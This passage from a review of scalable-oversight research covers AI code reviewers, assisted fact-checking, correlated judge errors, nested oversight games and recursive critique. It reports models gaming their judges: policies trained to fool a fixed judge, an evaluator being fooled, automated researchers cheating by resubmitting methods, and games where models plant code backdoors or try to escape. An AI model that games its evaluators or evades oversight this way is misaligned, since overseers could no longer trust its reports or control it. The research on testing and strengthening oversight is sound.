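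Critiques did not help significantly. McAleese and colleagues suspected that the critic was at a disadvantage, because the model had many attempts at writing a solution while the critic had only one at finding the bug. A stronger critic might have done better, since they used an early version without the search over longer critiques and didn't try giving it much more computing power.

Even so, this result deserves more weight than its place in an appendix suggests. Assisted evaluation is meant to help people reach the right verdict on work they find hard to judge, and this test measured whether they did. The successful tests instead counted bugs or asked people which critique they preferred. Saunders and colleagues had the same difficulty in 2022, when they tried using critiques to help people compare summaries.

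### Reviewing every proposed change

By late 2025, OpenAI was using AI reviewers on its own software. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) described a reviewer trained as part of the models behind Codex, the company's coding agent. Maja Trębacz had also worked on CriticGPT and, at DeepMind, on GopherCite. In a talk of the same name, Trębacz presented the reviewer as scalable oversight in practice, and said that people's ability to check code has to grow as fast as AI's ability to write it, or they end up in the "oh no zone", without reliable control.

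CriticGPT had not been suitable for everyday use. It was given only a question and an answer, whereas the new reviewer can search a project's whole codebase and run code to check suspected problems. Trębacz and colleagues found that this access helped it catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms.

They also made a different choice about false alarms. McAleese and colleagues had wanted critiques to be comprehensive, but programmers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues wanted the reviewer to comment only when the expected benefit is greater than the cost:

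P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a real bug would take a programmer 60 minutes to fix later, the comment takes 10 minutes to check, and a false alarm wastes another 20. If the reviewer is 60% sure the bug is real, the comment saves an average of 36 − 10 − 8 = 18 minutes. If it is only 20% sure, the comment wastes an average of 14 minutes (12 − 10 − 16 = −14), and the reviewer should not make it. This makes sense for ordinary bugs, but for a deliberately hidden flaw that could cause a disaster, the harm avoided would be so large that even a faint suspicion would be worth reporting.

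The system automatically reviewed every proposed change to OpenAI's code. By October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 proposed changes a day for outside users. Within OpenAI, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments, often with help from Codex. This suggests many of the comments were useful, although programmers may also accept harmless suggestions to avoid an argument.

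Trębacz and colleagues also tested the premise that evaluating work is easier than producing it. They took serious problems that an earlier reviewer had found and programmers had confirmed, and measured how many the new reviewer caught with different amounts of computing. It caught a large share of them with a small fraction of the computing Codex had used to write the code. But when they gave the reviewer less computing, its performance fell faster on code written by Codex than on code written by people. The test covered only confirmed problems, so it could not show how many bugs both the earlier reviewer and the programmers had missed.

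Codex and its reviewer use the same underlying model, so Trębacz and colleagues watched for signs that the model was learning to get past its own checks. They could not measure this directly, so they compared how people responded to the reviewer's comments. Programmers made changes after 46% of comments on code written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% for code written by people. Trębacz and colleagues considered the reviewer similarly effective in both cases. The comparison is reassuring about the problems that the reviewer reports. It is less informative about flaws that the model misses both when writing and when reviewing code, because those flaws would produce no comments.

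People used these reviews to decide which code to accept. To train Codex to write code, OpenAI relied on automated checks, where many false alarms are acceptable because no programmer has to read them. Trębacz and colleagues kept the two kinds of checking separate. A model trained to score well with the reviewer that people use might learn to write overly cautious code or adopt a style that the reviewer rates highly. Separation also helps keep the reviewer independent, since training against it would favour bugs that it misses.

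The 2018 agenda proposed training the model on the judgments of a human reviewer assisted by AI. In OpenAI's account of Codex, automated checks provide the training signal, and the assisted reviewer only checks finished work.

Trębacz and colleagues called over-reliance a serious risk because teams might treat a clean review as a guarantee. They saw fewer accepted changes that later needed a bug fix, but they did not measure how carefully people still read the code.

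### Evidence without a verdict

Google DeepMind warned in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that a person who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), it then tested which kinds of help lead to this over-reliance.

The task was to decide whether a sentence written by Gemini, Google's language model, was factually accurate. The researchers used 1,918 sentences from answers to real users, for which trained raters had already established the correct verdicts. Another version of Gemini fact-checked each sentence by splitting it into claims, searching the web for pages that supported or contradicted each one, selecting quotations, explaining its reasoning and giving a verdict. After WebGPT and GopherCite, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had suggested looking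 for opposing evidence in this way.

The AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time. People recruited online were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% when several of them voted on each sentence. The AI was much less accurate when it was unsure, so people might still help in those cases.

The researchers measured the AI's confidence by running it 50 times on each sentence, discarding runs with formatting errors and counting how many of the rest agreed. If 18 of 30 usable runs called a sentence accurate, the AI's confidence was 60%. They had people judge the 280 sentences on which confidence was 62% or lower. The AI was right on 60.5% of these and the human vote on 71.3%. Using the human verdicts for these sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

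They then tested nine kinds of help on the difficult sentences, with a different group of people for each. The results depended on whether the AI's own verdict was right:

| Help shown | Raters' accuracy when the AI was right | Raters' accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
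| Verdict only | Higher than without help | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher than without help | Lower than without help |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | About 45% |
| Two opposing cases, as in a debate | No clear change | No clear change |

The figure of 45% follows from the raters' overall accuracy of 69.8%. With a full explanation, people did very well when the AI was right but worse than chance when it was wrong. Neither adding the AI's confidence nor warning people that the AI could be mistaken prevented this. In a separate test, people relied too much on the explanation even when offered double pay for being accurate enough.

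Showing people selected quotations without any reasoning or verdict worked best. It raised overall accuracy on the difficult sentences from 67.3% to 73.3% and did not make people noticeably less accurate when the AI was wrong. The AI may find the right evidence even when it reaches the wrong conclusion. The debate format avoided over-reliance but didn't help, perhaps because people had to read twice as much text and the model had not been trained to argue both sides.

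One problem with critiques like CriticGPT's is that they tell reviewers what is wrong before they have formed their own opinion. A programmer can at least check a reported bug by running the code. When a claim is harder to check, it may be safer for the assistant to collect the evidence and leave the conclusion to the reviewer.

People given quotations raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%, with several votes on each sentence. Part of this improvement probably came from practice, because many of them had done the task before. In a later round, experienced raters working without help brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%. By then quotations made no significant difference, and a full explanation with a verdict and confidence made people less accurate than they were alone. Assistance that helps beginners can make the same people less accurate a few weeks later, so researchers have to keep testing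 the assistance as well as the model.

Jain and colleagues could measure all this only because trained raters had established the correct verdicts, and establishing them will be harder as AI takes on harder questions. They measured the accuracy of the assisted ratings but did not train a model on them. Seven years after the agenda appeared, they listed recursive reward modeling among the techniques that researchers had proposed but not yet evaluated on realistic tasks.

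## Can each assistant help train the next? Tests of repeated oversight, 2025 to 2026

The 2018 agenda's argument by induction works only if errors stay bounded from one agent to the next. Leike and colleagues did not settle whether training would amplify or dampen those errors.

Suppose each layer of assistance preserves a correct judgement 95% of the time, independently of the other layers. The judgement would still be correct about 90% of the time after two layers, and about 60% of the time after ten (0.95¹⁰). For it to still be correct 95% of the time after ten layers, each layer would have to preserve it about 99.5% of the time.

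This calculation assumes that every mistake is permanent. If each layer also repairs half of the wrong judgements it receives, the share of correct judgements levels off at about 91%. That level depends as much on the rate of repair as on the rate of error.

Layers may also fail on the same cases. If all ten failed on the same 5% of cases, the chain would be right 95% of the time, more often than if their failures were independent. But no layer could correct another's mistakes. And if researchers had used similar models to measure that 95%, they might have missed the same cases, so the true figure could be lower.

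### Similar models make similar mistakes

One remedy the agenda suggested was to use several agents together, so that one catches what another misses. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much independent evidence such a group provides. Their main group consisted of five small open models with two prompts each, which made ten judges. Each judge chose the better of two answers. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they always coincide. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent judges:

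effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

For ten judges, the result is about 3.5.

Stronger models were more accurate, but their errors overlapped more. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and each was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Adding five weaker models to a group of six strong ones doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the majority vote of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone.

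*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) had already reported that models' errors become more alike as they become more capable. The judges in these studies did not supervise one another, but a chain of frontier models, each supervising the next, would probably still share many blind spots, and adding another company's model might not remove them.

### Rating the overseer and the overseen

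In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how reliable each layer would be. They studied "nested scalable oversight", in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which is then trusted to oversee the next.

They represented a single step as a game between a Guard, which tries to maintain oversight, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat it. Models played both roles against one another, and the researchers used the results to give each model a separate rating for each role, on the Elo scale that chess players use. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, then

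P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance, and a lead of 400 points gives it about 91%.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability. For this they used its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play at all, then rise steadily, and finally level off once the model plays perfectly. A simple counting game with a known winning strategy roughly followed this pattern. The four games meant to resemble oversight gave more varied results:

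| Game | The Guard's task | Ratings as general ability rose | Estimated success across a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers talk and vote to find the one secret enemy among them | Both rose, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is defending the right answer | Guards rose, Houdinis stayed flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a hidden fault that a model has planted in a program | Both rose, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
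| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping, in a story that a third model narrates | Guards rose, Houdinis stayed mostly flat | 9.4% |

The last column gives the chance of getting all the way from a trusted model to one rated 400 points higher, using the best number of steps. To calculate it, Engels and colleagues divided the gap into n equal steps and multiplied the Guard's chances:

P(success) = p1 × p2 × … × pn

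Smaller steps are each easier for the Guard, but it has to win all of them. Suppose a Guard has a 400-point advantage in the game over a Houdini of the same general ability, and both improve at the same rate. If the target is 400 points above the first Guard in general ability, the Guard has a 50% chance of success with a single step. Two steps is best, with a 76% chance in each and 58% overall. The overall chance falls to 56% with three steps and 31% with ten.

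Without that initial advantage, oversight succeeds 9% of the time with one step and 6% with two. Dividing the gap into steps therefore helps when the overseer already has the advantage against an equally capable opponent. When Guards also improve faster than Houdinis, as in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number of steps grows with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best for a limited range of gaps, and one step was best beyond it.

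The success rates, though they look alarming, are rough extrapolations, because the models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377 and no two were 400 points apart. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest Houdinis did not clearly win more than half of their games against the weakest Guards. More capable models planted working faults more often, but their working faults were no harder to detect than those of less capable models. The figure for Debate is the most encouraging but also the least informative, since a judge who guesses at random is right half the time.

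Multiplying the chances also assumes that the steps are independent. Engels and colleagues acknowledged that real steps might depend on one another in ways that make errors grow or shrink, and they tested only single steps.

The larger difference from the 2018 procedure is that these calculations involved no training. In them, a Houdini that loses a game becomes the next trusted Guard, although losing one game doesn't make a model trustworthy.

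### A judge under pressure from training

Training can make a judge's task harder, because it rewards whatever the judge wrongly accepts. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) studied this with a single layer of oversight. Two small language models learned to solve school mathematics problems, with rewards from a fixed judge that could not see the correct answers.

With one judge, six times the size of the smaller model, training raised the share of the model's answers that the judge accepted from 57% to 91%, while the share that was correct fell from 33% to 25%. The best judge took longer to fool but still accepted some wrong answers. In one of them, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

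In two comparisons that Wang had chosen in advance, the judge with the larger lead in ability over the model was fooled sooner. The work of Engels and colleagues suggests that the difference in ability decides the outcome, which would mean that a judge with a larger lead should last at least as long. How deeply training fooled a judge seemed to depend more on how well that judge could initially tell right answers from wrong ones. Wang tested only twelve combinations of model and judge, too few to separate the two explanations properly.

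Nearly all of these judges were at least as large as the models they judged, which made their task easier than an overseer's would be in a chain leading to stronger and stronger models. A success rate measured before training, like those in the oversight games, may therefore be weak evidence of how well the same judge would work as a source of reward.

### Is it easier to criticize a critique?

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) extended the premise that judging an answer is easier than producing it. By the same reasoning, judging a critique might be easier than writing one, and judging a critique of a critique might be easier still. For example, a long proof may be too hard to review, but a critique of it already identifies the steps that matter.

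They first tested this with 32 graduates and multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams. Some participants answered the questions alone. At the first level of critique, others compared two of those answers, explained which reasoning was better and gave their own answer. At the second level, participants compared two of these critiques, and at the third, they compared two critiques of critiques. Everyone could also see the work from the levels below.

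Accuracy on school mathematics rose from 66% for people working alone to 83%, 91% and 94% at the three levels. On a hard English test, it rose from 49% to 58%, 61% and 67%. Participants at the higher levels generally took no longer, and they were more confident.

A third-level verdict should be somewhat more accurate simply because more people contribute to it. It takes seven pieces of work: two answers, two critiques, two critiques of critiques and the final judgement. Wen and colleagues therefore compared it with a vote among seven people who had each answered alone. The vote was less accurate, at 86% in mathematics and 57% in English, so the critiques did add something. It is less certain that the third level itself helped, because each test had 64 questions and the third level got only two more right than the second in mathematics and four more in English.

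The experiment closest to the 2018 proposal had a model write the answers and the critiques, on questions that it answered better than the participants did. The participants then gave the final verdict, with these results:

| Test and model | People alone | Shown AI answers | Also shown AI critiques | Also shown critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
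| Mathematics, larger model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, smaller model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, larger model | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

Most of the improvement came from just seeing the model's answers. Critiques helped in three of the four cases, but the last layer made people less accurate in three. These differences are small and could be noise, but they don't support the claim that each added level makes oversight easier.

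When models did all the judging, extra levels usually brought little or no improvement. The researchers also recorded what happened when both pieces of work a model received were right, when both were wrong, and when they disagreed. These results correspond closely to the error and repair rates in the arithmetic above.

On difficult questions, Qwen2.5 14B kept the right answer 97% to 99% of the time when both inputs were right, but recovered it only 1% to 2% of the time when both were wrong. When one input was right, it chose correctly a little over half the time. Gemma2 9B, another small model, recovered from two wrong inputs 14% of the time at the first level, 5% at the second and 3% at the third. Later layers mostly passed on whatever the earlier ones agreed on, so there was very little of the error damping hoped for in the agenda.

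*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why adding layers of judges may not help. If each judge sees only what the layer below passes on, no later judge can have more information than an earlier one. A later judge can still find a mistake in reasoning that an earlier one overlooked. But if the first layer drops a crucial fact, as happened with the marriage proposal in the book summaries, later judges can't recover it without access to the original work or some way to test it.

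A single test may greatly help models that are revising their own work. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which models from three companies criticized and revised their own work for ten rounds without outside feedback. The amount that changed from round to round fell by 55%, as the models increasingly just reworded their work. One verification step in the third round was enough to get them making substantial changes again.

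Wen and colleagues did not train a new model at any level, and their critics all worked on the same question. They tested whether people can use a chain of critiques, which recursive reward modeling requires, but not whether training on the resulting judgements would produce a better agent.

### Training the judge of the judge

The closest thing to the full procedure came from mathematics. In November 2025, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, described a model that writes proofs in ordinary language. Mathematicians first scored each proof in a set as 1 if it was complete, 0.5 if it had minor errors or 0 if it was fatally flawed. The researchers then trained a verifier to list the problems in a proof and predict the mathematicians' score.

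This reward had a loophole. If the experts gave a proof 0.5, a verifier that also gave 0.5 earned full marks even if the problem it described did not exist. So the experts also scored the verifier's reports, and the researchers used these scores to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported problems are real and justify the score. The new reward multiplied the two:

reward = accuracy of the score × quality of the report

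The formula also includes a check on format. A report that invents a problem now gets no reward if the meta-verifier rejects that problem, even if the report's score is right. The average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy. But the meta-verifier supplied both the reward and this measurement, so the verifier may partly have learned to write whatever the meta-verifier rates highly.

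Next, the verifier's scores became the reward for a model that writes proofs. As that model improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so experts labelled its new proofs with the help of several of the verifier's reports. Their labels then trained a better verifier, which made the whole process very nearly the same as the 2018 procedure.

The researchers then began to automate the labeling of proofs. The verifier wrote many reports on each new proof, and repeated meta-verification decided which of the reported problems were real. If enough reports with the lowest score were confirmed, the proof received that score, and if no reported problem was confirmed, it received a 1. Unclear cases went to experts or were discarded. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones completely.

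Errors do not seem to have grown uncontrollably. Mathematicians who marked the final model's best proofs found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. This is good evidence that several rounds can work in a field where a proof is either sound or not and experts can check the result at the end, but the agenda was meant for tasks without such a check.

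Shao and colleagues did train again at each stage, but did not keep the assistant and trainee separate. Each proof-writing model started as a copy of the verifier, and the next verifier started from a model that combined both skills. The agenda allowed this, but the argument by induction then applies less directly.

Other designs from 2026 also train more than one role, usually with a more reliable source of reward than an assisted person. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), researchers trained a verifier, then froze it while they trained a second model to revise its answers using the verifier's feedback. The second model's final answers improved by a third, and its first attempts, made with no verifier present, improved by almost as much. But the reward came from known correct answers, so a mistaken verifier could cause useless revisions without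 teaching the model that a wrong answer was right.

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) uses a similar safeguard. A weaker model criticizes a stronger one, and the researchers keep a critique for training only if it is relevant and leads the stronger model to a correct answer. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), one system fills the roles of all the layers and earns separate rewards for solving tasks, splitting them up and writing the criteria for grading them. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a method in which one model takes turns writing answers, judging them and judging those judgments. This method does not train a new agent with the help of an older one that people already trust.

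Such a loop may need only a few answers known to be correct, though how many is an open question. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports that training on a model's judgements at first worked about as well as training on correct answers, but the trained model then learned to fool its evaluator. Mixing in a small number of known answers kept the training stable.

### What one generation passes to the next

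A flaw can also spread through a chain without any judge making a mistake, if new models learn from old ones. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave a model a trait such as flattery or superstitious optimism, then trained each new model on the previous one's output, in some cases for 20 generations.

When every generation started from the same original model, the trait usually persisted or faded. It grew substantially in only 12 of the 270 runs that used documents as training text. But traits grew reliably, sometimes to an extreme, when each generation started from its predecessor's weights and learned to prefer the predecessor's answers to the original model's. Restarting from the original model each time mostly prevented this.

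These chains had no overseer looking for mistakes and no harder task at each step, so they differ substantially from recursive reward modeling. They still suggest that starting each new agent afresh, instead of continuing to train the last one, is a simple precaution. The joint training that Leike and colleagues thought more practical would make that difficult.

The loop in OpenAI's 2022 plan, in which AI systems help align their successors, has also had a first small test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 devise further training for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored close to the released model on ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. This tested only one step of the loop. Chen and colleagues judged success by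 benchmarks, and chose these failures partly because benchmarks for them already existed. Even so, across all their experiments they found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, such as submitting the same method again in the hope of scoring higher by chance.

A longer chain would need evidence that is harder to get. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers a programme in which AI agents help to assess whether the next generation is secretly pursuing its own goals. If that generation will then do the same job, people have to estimate both whether it is safe and whether they will be able to check its research well enough to judge the generation after it.
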